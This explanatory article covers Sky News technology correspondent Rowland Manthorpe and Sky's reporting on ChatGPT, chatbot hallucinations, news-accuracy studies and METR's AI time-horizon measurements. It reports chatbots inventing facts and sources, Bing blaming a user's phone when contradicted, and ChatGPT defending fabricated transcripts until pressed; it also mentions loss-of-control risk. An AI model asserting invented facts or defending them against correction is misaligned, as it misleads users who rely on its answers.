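# Rowland Manthorpe's Sky News coverage of ChatGPT and the 2023 generative AI boom

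## Manthorpe, Sky News and the arrival of ChatGPT

Rowland Manthorpe is the technology correspondent of Sky News, the British broadcaster. He held that post when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions and writes text on request, on 30 November 2022. He remained in it through 2023, when Microsoft and Google released rivals and artificial intelligence became a daily news subject. His job in those months was to explain an unfamiliar technology to a general audience. Only a handful of traceable items show him doing this, and most are short podcast summaries.

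Manthorpe started as a freelance writer for the Guardian, the Observer, the Sunday Telegraph and The Atlantic, among others, according to TV Newsroom, a website that profiles television journalists. He became associate editor of the technology magazine WIRED UK in October 2015 and senior editor in January 2018, then moved to Sky that August. SXSW London, a festival where he has spoken, credits him with exclusive stories about Google and Facebook at WIRED and with launching the magazine's first politics section. Its biography also mentions work in policy, a co-written novel and the Ben Pimlott Prize for political writing, which he won in 2006.

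Manthorpe had written about technology companies and their power, and his early work at Sky did the same. Seven months before ChatGPT appeared, he was a guest on Sky News' *Elon Musk* (2022), an episode of the broadcaster's daily podcast about Musk's pledge to buy Twitter for $44bn. He and the other guest, David Ryan Polgar, a technology ethicist and adviser to TikTok, discussed the trouble Musk could expect if he loosened the moderation of tweets and published the site's algorithm. By 2026 the emphasis had moved to AI. London Tech Week, an industry conference, described Manthorpe as the Sky correspondent who "covers AI" and listed him for a session on 9 June 2026 about using AI to solve global problems.

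### Generative AI, language models and chatbots

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video in response to a request. Image generators such as OpenAI's DALL-E 2 had attracted attention earlier in 2022. ChatGPT worked in text and was built on a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next.

Given the unfinished sentence "The reporter asked the minister a", a language model calculates a probability for every possible next word, perhaps 0.80 for "question", 0.05 for "favour" and almost nothing for "giraffe" (illustrative figures). The program picks one of the more likely words, adds it to the sentence, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. A few hundred repetitions produce a short article. The model actually works with tokens, which are whole words or parts of words, but the principle is the same.

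The probabilities come from training. The model receives some real text and assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and a training program compares these with the word that came next. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the correct word would have received a slightly higher probability. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct word. If the correct word was "question", a model that gave it 0.80 has an error of about 0.22, and a model that gave it 0.05 has an error of about 3.0. Training lowers the average error over an enormous quantity of text. Grammar, common facts and the conventions of a news report or a sonnet all help predict the next word, so a large enough model learns a good deal of each.

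A model trained only in this way continues text. It may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer, because lists of questions are common in its training material. To make ChatGPT, OpenAI further trained a model from its GPT-3.5 series on example conversations that people had written and on people's rankings of alternative replies. This made the model usable as a chatbot, a program that users talk to in ordinary language. Each time the user sends a message, the chatbot gives the model the conversation so far to continue, so it can refer back to earlier messages.

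The model and the chatbot are separate, so one company's product can run on another company's model. Microsoft put an OpenAI model into its search engine, Bing, in February 2023. Google built its chatbot, Bard, on its own model.

### The release of ChatGPT

Little about ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 suggested a turning point. Developers had been able to build products on GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, since 2020. ChatGPT mainly widened access by letting anyone type a request into a web page and get a fluent reply for free.

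OpenAI's staff expected modest interest in ChatGPT. According to an account that the software developer Willison (2023) quoted on his blog a year later, many employees who had not worked on it, including some in safety roles, did not realise that the company had released it. Some who did know bet on how many people would try it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president tweeted that it had reached 1 million users within five days. The company had called the launch a "low-key research preview", a phrase that became an office joke and that employees had made into laptop stickers.

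The account of the betting pool comes from one unnamed employee, and the figure of one million users comes from a tweet by a company officer, so neither source is independent. The later growth was much larger than any uncertainty in the early figures. In *AI Chatbots*, an editorial in Informatics, Bryant (2023) reported that ChatGPT had more than 100 million users by February 2023, a hundredfold rise in about ten weeks.

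*Search engine wars* (2023), the 10 February episode of Sky News' daily podcast, covered the new Bing and had Manthorpe as a guest. It is the only item from ChatGPT's first year that can be tied to him by name.

### Who covered AI at Sky

Tom Clarke, Sky's science and technology editor, also covered the story and was more senior than Manthorpe. In British broadcasting, an "editor" with a subject in the title is usually a leading on-air specialist. The trade publication Press Gazette identifies Clarke as a former science editor of ITV News and Channel 4 News. His beat overlapped with Manthorpe's before the AI boom began. When the podcast looked back on 2022, Clarke discussed both the energy crisis and the year's upheavals at the big technology companies.

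Several of the best-known Sky items on AI from this period are Clarke's. In March 2023 he was a guest on the Sky News podcast episode *Is AI becoming too clever?*, about regulation and control, along with Catherine Breslin, a machine learning scientist who helped develop Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. He also ran the experiment, which Sky announced on 6 July 2023, in which ChatGPT acted as a news reporter. He discussed it on Sky News' *Could AI make this podcast?* with Kris Fagerlie, the coder who built the system with him. In February 2025 Clarke questioned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in Paris, the morning after a group led by Musk bid $97.4bn for the company. Sky News reported Altman's answer, that OpenAI was "not for sale". None of this work is Manthorpe's, but it could easily be credited to him by mistake because both men had "technology" in their titles and worked for the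 same programmes.

Other colleagues also covered parts of the subject. After the telecoms company BT said it expected AI to contribute to up to 10,000 job cuts over a decade, the guests on Sky News' *Could AI really take your job?* were Paul Kelso, Sky's business correspondent, and Mary Towers, an employment rights expert from the Trades Union Congress. Manthorpe discussed Musk's offer for Twitter in April 2022, but the podcast's November episode on the company, *Musk and Twitter*, three weeks into Musk's ownership, featured the technology reporter Tom Acres.

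The choice of correspondent may have depended as much on who was available as on any plan to have Clarke cover policy and science, Kelso jobs, and Manthorpe companies and their products. The Bing episode would fit such a plan, but it is only one episode, and a daily podcast also has to book whoever is free.

The job title alone also doesn't identify Manthorpe. Sky News' *TikTok and its possible US ban* (2024), the podcast's episode of 24 April 2024, introduced a guest, Arthi Nachiappan, as "our technology correspondent". She was previously an economics correspondent at The Times. TV Newsroom lists both her and Manthorpe under that title, so a reference from 2024 or later to a report by "Sky's technology correspondent" could mean either of them unless it gives a name.

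### The items that name him

Five dated items between the Twitter podcast of April 2022 and the conference of June 2026 can be attributed to Manthorpe. They include a November 2025 article on AI and an appearance the following spring on the Sky News podcast *Why the dangers of Mythos AI may be a myth* (2026), about a model that its developer, Anthropic, had decided not to release to the public.

| Date | Item | His part | Evidence |
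|---|---|---|---|
| 28 April 2022 | Podcast on Musk's bid for Twitter, 18m 45s | One of two guests | Show notes from Sky News |
| 10 February 2023 | Podcast on Bing and ChatGPT, 19m 46s | One of two guests | Show notes from Sky News |
| November 2025 | Article on AI | Author | Full text |
| 22 April 2026 | Podcast on Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 15m | Only guest | Show notes from Sky News |
| 9 June 2026 | Conference session on AI and global problems | Listed participant | Programme entry from London Tech Week |

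Show notes, the published summaries of podcast episodes, are good evidence of when Manthorpe spoke, on what subject and with whom, but poor evidence of what he thought. They cover the whole episode, so a striking claim in the notes or title might reflect the producers' framing, the host's question or another guest's answer. The three podcasts total about 54 minutes, and he shared all of that time with a host and much of it with a second guest.

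The conference entry gives only his post and subject in 2026. The November 2025 article is the one item that has his own words at length. He wrote it three years after the release of ChatGPT, when the technology had changed a great deal, so it would be a mistake to assume he held the same views in 2023.

The longest gap in the list runs from February 2023 to November 2025, which covers most of the boom. The list contains no report by Manthorpe on Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, and no interview from 2023 with the leader of any frontier lab (a company, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, that builds the most capable models). These would have been obvious assignments for a British technology correspondent, so their absence probably reflects the difficulty of tracing his coverage more than gaps in the coverage itself.

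The podcast's schedule supports that reading. It released 50 episodes from 7 March to 15 May 2023, which are still listed with summaries under the programme's later name, Sky News' *This Is Why*. Manthorpe appears in none of them. Only one episode, the one with Clarke, was about AI, although in those ten weeks OpenAI released GPT-4, Bard opened to British users and a widely signed open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful systems. The other 49 covered subjects such as the coronation, the war in Ukraine, the local elections and vaping. The podcast therefore gave its technology correspondent few occasions to appear, and its summaries don't cover any work he did for Sky's television bulletins and website during that period.

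## What chatbots could do in 2023, and why they made things up

The Sky News podcast of 10 February 2023 came at the end of a week in which Microsoft and Google both announced chatbots for internet search. According to its show notes, the host, Niall Paterson, brought in Manthorpe to explore what Microsoft's chatbot could do, and computer scientist Jeff Dalton to discuss whether it could change how people search.

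Sky News described ChatGPT in the notes as "a system that learns and generates human-like responses to search requests". That description fits the new Bing better, because Bing looked up current web pages before it answered. In early 2023 ChatGPT didn't search the web and wrote from what its model had learned in training. Both could produce false statements, for partly different reasons.

### Links and generated answers

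The Guardian reported that Microsoft had invested $10bn in OpenAI and in return could use an improved version of its technology in Bing. Google announced Bard on Monday 6 February, Microsoft presented the new Bing the next day, and Google streamed a demonstration from Paris on the Wednesday. *The AP asked Bing about sports news on LeBron's big day* (O'Brien, 2023), an Associated Press report, explained that Microsoft could take more risk than Google because Bing was a distant second in many markets and a small part of Microsoft's business, whereas Google depended on advertising alongside its search results.

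A conventional search engine matches a query against an index of pages, ranks the results and shows a list of links. The user chooses which to open and can see who published each one. A search chatbot retrieves text from some of those pages and gives it to a language model along with the question, and the model writes an answer. Researchers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Bing added footnotes linking to its sources. The method saves the user a lot of reading, but the software now selects and compares the sources, and the model can add something that none of them contains.

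Both companies' launch demonstrations contained errors. Redley (2023), in *Google, we have a problem*, described a promotional video in which Bard was asked which James Webb Space Telescope discoveries to tell a nine-year-old about. Bard answered that the telescope had taken the first pictures of planets outside the solar system. Astronomers had photographed one in 2004, long before the telescope launched. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 7% to 8% that Wednesday, although O'Brien noted that investors also seemed unimpressed by the thin Paris event.

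Microsoft's errors took longer to come out. In its demonstration, Bing summarised the clothing company Gap's accounts and compared them with those of its rival Lululemon. Dmitri Brereton checked the figures and found that Bing had made up many of them. For example, it gave Lululemon's diluted earnings per share as $1.65, when the correct figure was $2.00. Willison (2023), in *Bing*, publicised these findings on 15 February, five days after the podcast. He also repeated a complaint that Bing had wrongly described a cordless vacuum cleaner as having a 16-foot cord, then apologised when it turned out that a corded version existed.

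The Associated Press ran its own test on 8 February, asking Bing for the most important sports news of the past 24 hours. Its reporters expected to read that the basketball player LeBron James had broken the career scoring record. Bing instead described the Super Bowl, which was still four days away. Its account gave the Philadelphia Eagles a 31-28 win over the Kansas City Chiefs and included the lengths of throws and three songs from Rihanna's half-time show. The Chiefs won the real game 38-35.

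### How a language model invents a fact

A hallucination is a false statement or invented source that a language model presents as fact. To help explain the cause, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* how they asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. His birthday is in the autumn, but in three attempts the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January.

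Training teaches a model that a birthday consists of a day and a month. A celebrity's birthday appears in thousands of documents, so the model learns to give that date a high probability. A little-known researcher's birthday may appear once or not at all, and a person's name gives no clue to the date, so the model spreads its probability over many dates. The program still has to choose a next word, and unless "I don't know" is a likely continuation, it will choose a date that looks exactly like one the model has learned reliably.

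Chatbots invent sources in the same way. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and each gave a plausible but wrong answer. Two also named the wrong university, one Harvard and the other MIT. The models had learned how computer scientists phrase their titles and where they tend to study, but not this particular fact.

The paper puts a lower limit on such errors by comparing generation with an easier task, judging whether a statement is true. The test for that task mixes true statements with an equal number of random false ones. It counts the model as accepting a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. With |V| for the number of valid statements, the result is:

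generation error rate ≥ 2 × (judgement error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the real frequencies for the statements it accepts, and is usually small after the first stage of training. Suppose a model misjudges 10% of birthday statements. There are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so |V|/|E| is about 0.003, and at least 19.7% minus δ of the birthdays the model generates will be wrong. The paper also derives a rule of thumb that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model that has just finished this stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Both results hold even if every statement in the training text is true.

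Neither result makes hallucination inevitable in a finished chatbot, since a program that always answered "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Companies train their models further after this stage, partly to reduce errors. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, blamed the scoring of benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks that developers use to compare models. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. If benchmarks deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would average −0.4, so abstaining would be better.

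This differs from the usual explanation in 2023, when Willison wrote that language models have no concept of truth and only complete sentences in a statistically probable way. That explains the confident tone of a false answer, but it suggests that nothing inside a model indicates when an answer is likely to be wrong. Kalai and colleagues cite research showing that a model's internal activity helps predict whether its answer is correct. If so, developers can reduce hallucination by rewarding models for expressing doubt, without abandoning language models.

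Web search can supply the missing fact, but the model may not use it. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2026 paper, analyses cases in which the evidence in a request supports one answer but a different answer is more common in the training text. The model can then give the more common answer. Something similar may explain Bing's Super Bowl story, since reports of finished games are plentiful and follow a standard form.

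### Outdated answers, misread sources and lies

Some wrong answers have other causes. Big Issue North's *Is it good to chat?* (2023) reports that ChatGPT, when asked about Bard, replied that it knew of no such product as of September 2021, the end of its training data. The answer was out of date, but ChatGPT had not made anything up.

An outdated answer can turn into a hallucination. On 12 February 2023 a Bing user asked where the film *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing. Bing replied that it would open on 16 December 2022, which was two months earlier. When the user objected, Bing then said the current year was 2022 and suggested that the user's phone might have a virus. Willison found the exchange on Reddit and judged the screenshots genuine because they matched other users' experiences.

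Bing could also misread a real source. In March 2023 Willison noted that Bing had told users Google had shut Bard down, citing a news article as proof. The article was about Bard making that false claim, which Bard had taken from a joke on an internet forum. Readers could have found Bing's mistake by opening the article, which they can't do when a source is invented.

To lie, a speaker must believe a statement is false and want someone else to believe it. A chatbot can guess a birthday wrong without doing either. Researchers study whether AI systems can deceive deliberately, but an ordinary hallucination isn't evidence of deliberate deception.

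### Sky's AI reporter

Sky announced an AI reporter five months after the Bing podcast. To create it, Clarke and Fagerlie set up two copies of ChatGPT, one instructed to act as a reporter and the other as an editor. A program collected articles from selected news websites and fed them to ChatGPT. The "reporter" proposed a story, the "editor" criticised it, and they went back and forth several times. The editor also wrote a request for an illustration, which the system automatically sent to the image generator Stable Diffusion. Clarke discussed the method in an interview with the trade publication TVBEurope.

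Tobitt reports in *Sky News identifies the major 'red flag' around AI-powered news reporting* that the system pitched eight ideas within 20 minutes and chose one about heatwaves and public health. It wrote a 300-word article and the script for a 90-second television report. A computer-generated presenter with the face and voice of a Sky producer delivered the report. Clarke thought the script read much like one of his own. When asked for experts, the system usually found real academics with suitable qualifications and supplied their email addresses.

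But Sky also found that it had fabricated expert evidence. One pitch proposed that spilt milk could make motorways safer. The system had apparently combined a report of a milk lorry crashing on the M6 with environmental stories. It also cited an American study showing that milk binds grit together, but no such study existed. Clarke called this "a more dangerous form of lying" than obvious misinformation because it was plausible enough to fool a science journalist. "Lying" misdescribes how the system produced the claim, but Clarke was right that it could mislead a reader.

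The editor was poorly equipped to catch the invented study. Clarke explained that both roles ran on the same model, and the criteria he mentioned for the editor were relevance, newsworthiness and timeliness. An editor with those instructions can reject a dull story, but it can't independently check whether a study exists. That would have required a person or a search of academic publications.

The test was a good way to show viewers what they had mostly heard described. ChatGPT could write competent television news, but its fluent text might have no basis in fact. It also needed a lot of help. The project took about a month, and at times five people were in the room trying to make it work.

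The trial couldn't show how often ChatGPT made things up. If the fabricated study counts as one failure in one random attempt, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 100% at the usual 95% confidence level. Different instructions or a newer model might also have changed the result. Clarke found that the system did well on some runs and badly on others, and he treated that inconsistency as a finding. A trial of one improvised system couldn't support his broader conclusion that AI would "absolutely not" replace the human role.

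### Measuring the errors

Sky returned to the problem two years later in *Can we trust ChatGPT despite it 'hallucinating' answers?* (Coates, 2025), in which its deputy political editor described how ChatGPT had fabricated entire transcripts of a podcast he presents. It defended them when he objected and backed down only after he kept pressing. Coates could recognise the inventions because he knew what he had said on the podcast, but most users asking for a transcript would not have that knowledge.

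Unlike Clarke's report, Coates's included a measured error rate. He cited OpenAI's tests on publicly available facts, in which its o3 model hallucinated in 33% of answers and o4-mini in 48%. These figures apply to one set of questions, not to everything people ask ChatGPT. He also printed ChatGPT's explanation of why its errors had increased, but it concerned another model, GPT-4o. A chatbot's account of its own faults comes from the same process as its other answers, and Coates admitted he didn't know whether to trust ChatGPT's explanation. Manthorpe covered AI's unreliability himself that November.

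The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, published a broader assessment in October 2025. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries evaluated more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) reported a significant problem in 45% of answers. That total includes faults other than factual errors, such as missing or misleading attribution, which affected 31%. Major inaccuracies, including hallucinated details and outdated information, affected 20%.

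A study from February 2026 examined where the errors came from. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, put 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC stories to six models with web search. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 95.0% and GPT-5 85.0%. The average across all six was 88.1%. When the researchers removed the answer options in a smaller test, accuracy fell from about 87% to about 70%, which is probably closer to what users experience. They sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause:

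| Cause | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Found little or no relevant material | 38.8% |
| Used a related source with different details | 32.7% |
| Found the information but gave it in an unusable format | 9.2% |
| Put its own reasoning or prior beliefs above the evidence | 8.2% |
| Attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place | 4.5% |
| Misread the correct source | 3.3% |
| Confused dates or gave outdated information | 1.8% |
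| Dropped a qualification, such as "proposed" | 1.5% |

Most of the trouble was in finding the right page. When asked in Hindi what share of the world's merchant sailors were Indian, one model answered 10%, using an English-language industry site that gave 10-12%. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%. The model's answer had a real source, so it wasn't a hallucination in the usual sense. The breakdown of cases is approximate because the three language models that sorted them agreed unanimously on only 54.5% of them.

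Accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers added a false detail to a question. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two members of the team, reports that four leading models scored 88-96% on normal questions and 19-70% on the altered ones. GPT-5 had the lowest score and Grok 4 the highest. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false details but still got only 55% of the answers right.

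Chatbots did better against well-known propaganda. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that monitors false claims online, tested six chatbots in July 2026. They wrote 30 questions about 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran, and worded half the questions as if the story were true. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They left false claims wholly unchallenged less often than conventional search results did, although the AI summaries above those results did worse than the links. Fact-checkers had already investigated all 15 stories, which may explain much of the difference from Suzgun and colleagues' test, where the false details were small and new.

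The NPR result was also an improvement on NewsGuard's findings a year earlier. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that chatbots had become twice as likely to spread false claims in a year, after developers made them decline fewer questions and gave them access to the web. The NPR and NewsGuard tests used different questions, so they don't measure a trend precisely.

Chatbots still made mistakes about breaking news. From February 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several models about claims it was about to debunk, and recorded 39 major errors in five months. Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model accepted a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window as real. Some models corrected their answers after Full Fact published its articles, which they cited. The charity didn't give the total number of answers, so the error rate can't be calculated. Google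 objected that the Gemini models were out of date, and said that when it repeated the test, its website debunked the same claims.

Full Fact then began asking leading chatbots the same questions every day, which addresses the inconsistency Clarke had noticed in 2023. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff assessed answers to 22 questions over ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented old policies or figures as current, or gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Readers can often catch such mistakes by opening the cited page, but only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*).

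## How the reporting explained AI progress and risk

In early 2023, more British newspaper headlines were about the harm AI might do than about the mistakes it was already making. For *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, Roe and Perkins (2023) searched the Lexis news database for headlines containing terms such as "ChatGPT", "Bard" and "artificial intelligence". They collected 671 from 1 January to 30 May and sorted them into six themes drawn from the headlines themselves. The largest was "impending danger", with 248 headlines (37%), followed by explanations of the technology, with 173 (26%). Another 89 described useful things AI could do, and 77 described its failures or abuses, such as Bard's error about a space telescope. The rest were mostly journalists' experiments and jokes. The monthly total rose from 38 in January to 195 in May.

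Roe and Perkins found little difference between left-leaning and right-leaning papers. The danger theme ranged from 29% of headlines at the Daily Mail to 50% at the Daily Star, but those were the two smallest samples. They thought headlines on this theme sometimes leaned towards sensationalism. Headlines alone are not enough to judge this, because an alarming headline may sit above a careful article, and some of these headlines quoted real warnings, including one that OpenAI's chief executive gave to US senators. Sorting the headlines into themes also depended on the researchers' judgement, and the study covered newspapers, not Sky's bulletins.

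The danger theme also put very different risks together. One headline warned that AI would put a quarter of jobs at risk, and another mentioned Musk's fear of "annihilation". At least three kinds of risk need separating:

- Misuse: a person uses AI to do harm, for example to break into a company's computers.
- Economic disruption: AI does what its users want, and people lose work or whole industries change as a result.
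- Loss of human control: an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't stop it.

A UK government paper on the most capable AI systems found too little evidence to rule out that such systems could threaten human existence if they were misaligned (pursuing the wrong goals), misused or poorly controlled. It added that many experts thought this highly unlikely, because a system would have to outpace safeguards, gain control of critical systems and avoid being switched off.

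In the show notes for Clarke's podcast of 30 March 2023, Sky News asked whether people could keep AI under control. The government was then announcing its approach to regulating AI, which it hoped would build public trust. Neither the episode nor the newspaper headlines are evidence of Manthorpe's views. His own account of where AI was heading came more than two years later.

### Warner's argument

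Manthorpe (2025), in *Bigger than COVID?*, published on 29 November, reported an interview with Marc Warner, a former physicist who runs the British technology company Faculty. In March 2020 Faculty was modelling patient data for the NHS, and Warner saw infections doubling faster than the government seemed to appreciate. He and his brother Ben, a data scientist in Downing Street, explained this to Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's senior aide, and the country went into lockdown later that month. Warner told Manthorpe that AI was now following the same pattern. His argument has four steps:

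1. AI is improving exponentially.
2. The trend will probably last for "at least another five years".
3. AI is as good at as many things as it appears to be, so the effects will spread well beyond software.
4. Society can manage the disruption, but only if the government has a real plan.

Warner said AI would be "way bigger than COVID" if the second and third steps were both true. The headline had a question mark after the comparison, but also included the phrase "the graph that explains why AI is going to be so huge". News desks often write headlines, so the wording may not be Manthorpe's.

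Manthorpe wrote that AI models made things up and misunderstood instructions, and that ordinary benchmarks were too narrow to be a reliable guide. Near the end, he pointed out that Warner's data covered only software development and a 50% chance of success, which made it "hard to generalise from". Warner accepted that there might be a speculative bubble, but said this wouldn't make the technology less important.

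These are the right caveats, but they come after the dramatic comparison, and the article quotes no one who disagreed with Warner. Faculty sells AI services, so Warner also had a commercial interest in people taking AI seriously.

### What the graph measures

The graph comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. It shows each model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each model six times on every task, then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. In simplified form:

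p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, H is the model's 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, p is one half. Suppose, for illustration, that H is four hours and β is 1. The model would complete 80% of one-hour tasks but reach 99% only on tasks that take a person less than two and a half minutes. A business that needs reliable work therefore gets much less from the model than its four-hour time horizon suggests.

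A four-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people. AI agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

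Manthorpe described AI as "doubling capacity" and, in a later article, as getting "twice as good". The doubling refers to the length of the tasks AI can complete, which isn't quite the same. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

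### How fast, and for how long

If a quantity doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(m/d) in m months. Manthorpe's article used a doubling time of seven months. A year later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put METR's figure at about 3.6 months. The difference soon becomes very large:

| Period | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
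|---|---|---|
| One year | 3.3 times | 10 times |
| Two years | 11 times | 100 times |
| Five years | 380 times | 104,000 times |

The seven-month doubling time was the average since 2019. Four months before Manthorpe's article, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) mentioned that the doubling time might have fallen to four months in 2024. Warner's first step was therefore sound, and the rate in the article was probably too slow.

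His second step is harder to support. Around the end of 2025, the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Five years of growth at the slower rate would raise it to 1,900 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. The faster rate would raise it to about 520,000 hours, or more than 250 years of work, and no one has tasks that long to test a model on.

METR found that an exponential curve fitted the results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. But growth that will eventually level off can look exponential at first, and METR saw no slowdown it could use to estimate a ceiling. Warner expected progress to stop when companies ran out of energy for training. That doesn't establish when it would stop, and the article doesn't explain how he arrived at five years. If there is a bubble and it bursts, existing technology would remain, as Warner rightly said, but the crash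 could cut the spending that produces the next models.

In February, Manthorpe (2026) returned to the graph in a second, more sceptical article, *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*. METR had just tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which broke all previous records. Manthorpe reported the excitement, then explained that a business couldn't depend on a system that failed half the time, and that even 80% success wouldn't allow anything close to full automation. Joel Becker of METR told him in an interview, "We're increasingly nervous about the measurements that we're putting out there."

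The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gave it as about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range ran from close to the previous record-holder's five hours to 13 times that figure. METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model, and for many of those it could only guess how long a person would need.

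Manthorpe concluded that progress might be speeding up but "could just as easily be slowing down". That was a fair comment on one model, but less fair on the trend, which rests on many. ErnestScribbler (2026) later reanalysed the trend in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues had added longer tasks and found public models reaching up to 27 hours. Doubling every seven months from five hours would have given about 16 hours. The comparison is loose because the two sets of tasks differ, but it doesn't suggest a slowdown.

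### Beyond software

Warner's third step matters most for the comparison with COVID, because a technology that was good only at programming wouldn't reshape "how everything operates". METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but from very different starting points. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. Its tests also use self-contained tasks with clear measures of success, while most jobs involve other people and knowledge built up over time.

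The fastest gains may be confined to work that a computer can check. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers can train a model on such problems by automatically rewarding correct answers. This is much harder for a task such as choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define or slow to appear.

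METR's November 2026 update included some of these less clear-cut tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They were improving, though. METR rated newer models "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

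Manthorpe had touched on this gap when he called AI models "brilliant as toys but incompetent as assistants". *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) offers one test of that description by measuring whether AI agents can complete paid freelance projects. It used 240 projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and the median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. Each agent received the client's brief and files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's. In October 2025, a month before Manthorpe's article, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

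That result supports "incompetent as freelancers" better than "incompetent as assistants". The index excludes projects that require talking to a client, and an assistant usually does smaller jobs under supervision. Mazeika and colleagues cited other research in which models performed nearly as well as humans on writing, web searches and administrative tasks. Manthorpe's phrase was therefore too harsh even in 2025, although models did struggle with longer work.

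The score then rose quickly. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the July 2026 results, gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 16.1%. Part of the gain came from a second agent that reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, against $50 for its rivals. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November. At that rate the agent matches a professional on about two projects in five, so "incompetent" no longer fits, though a client would still have to reject most of its work.

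The July results raise a further problem for Warner's use of the graph. METR can use human time to measure difficulty because programming tasks that take people longer are generally harder for AI. That relationship didn't hold on the Remote Labor Index, so a model's time horizon in software is little help in predicting which freelance projects it can complete.

Tests inside companies also give lower results than the graph might suggest. Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' own figures. The extrapolations rely partly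 on a separate index of AI ability, so the gap is stronger evidence against applying the graph to ordinary work than against METR's measurements.

### The comparison with COVID

The comparison between AI and an epidemic is most useful as a lesson about timing. With steady doubling, the early numbers look small and most of the growth comes in the last few steps, which Warner described as "Nothing, nothing, nothing, everything." People who wait for obvious effects will therefore act late. Warner recognised this in an epidemic in 2020, but that isn't evidence that AI will follow the same course.

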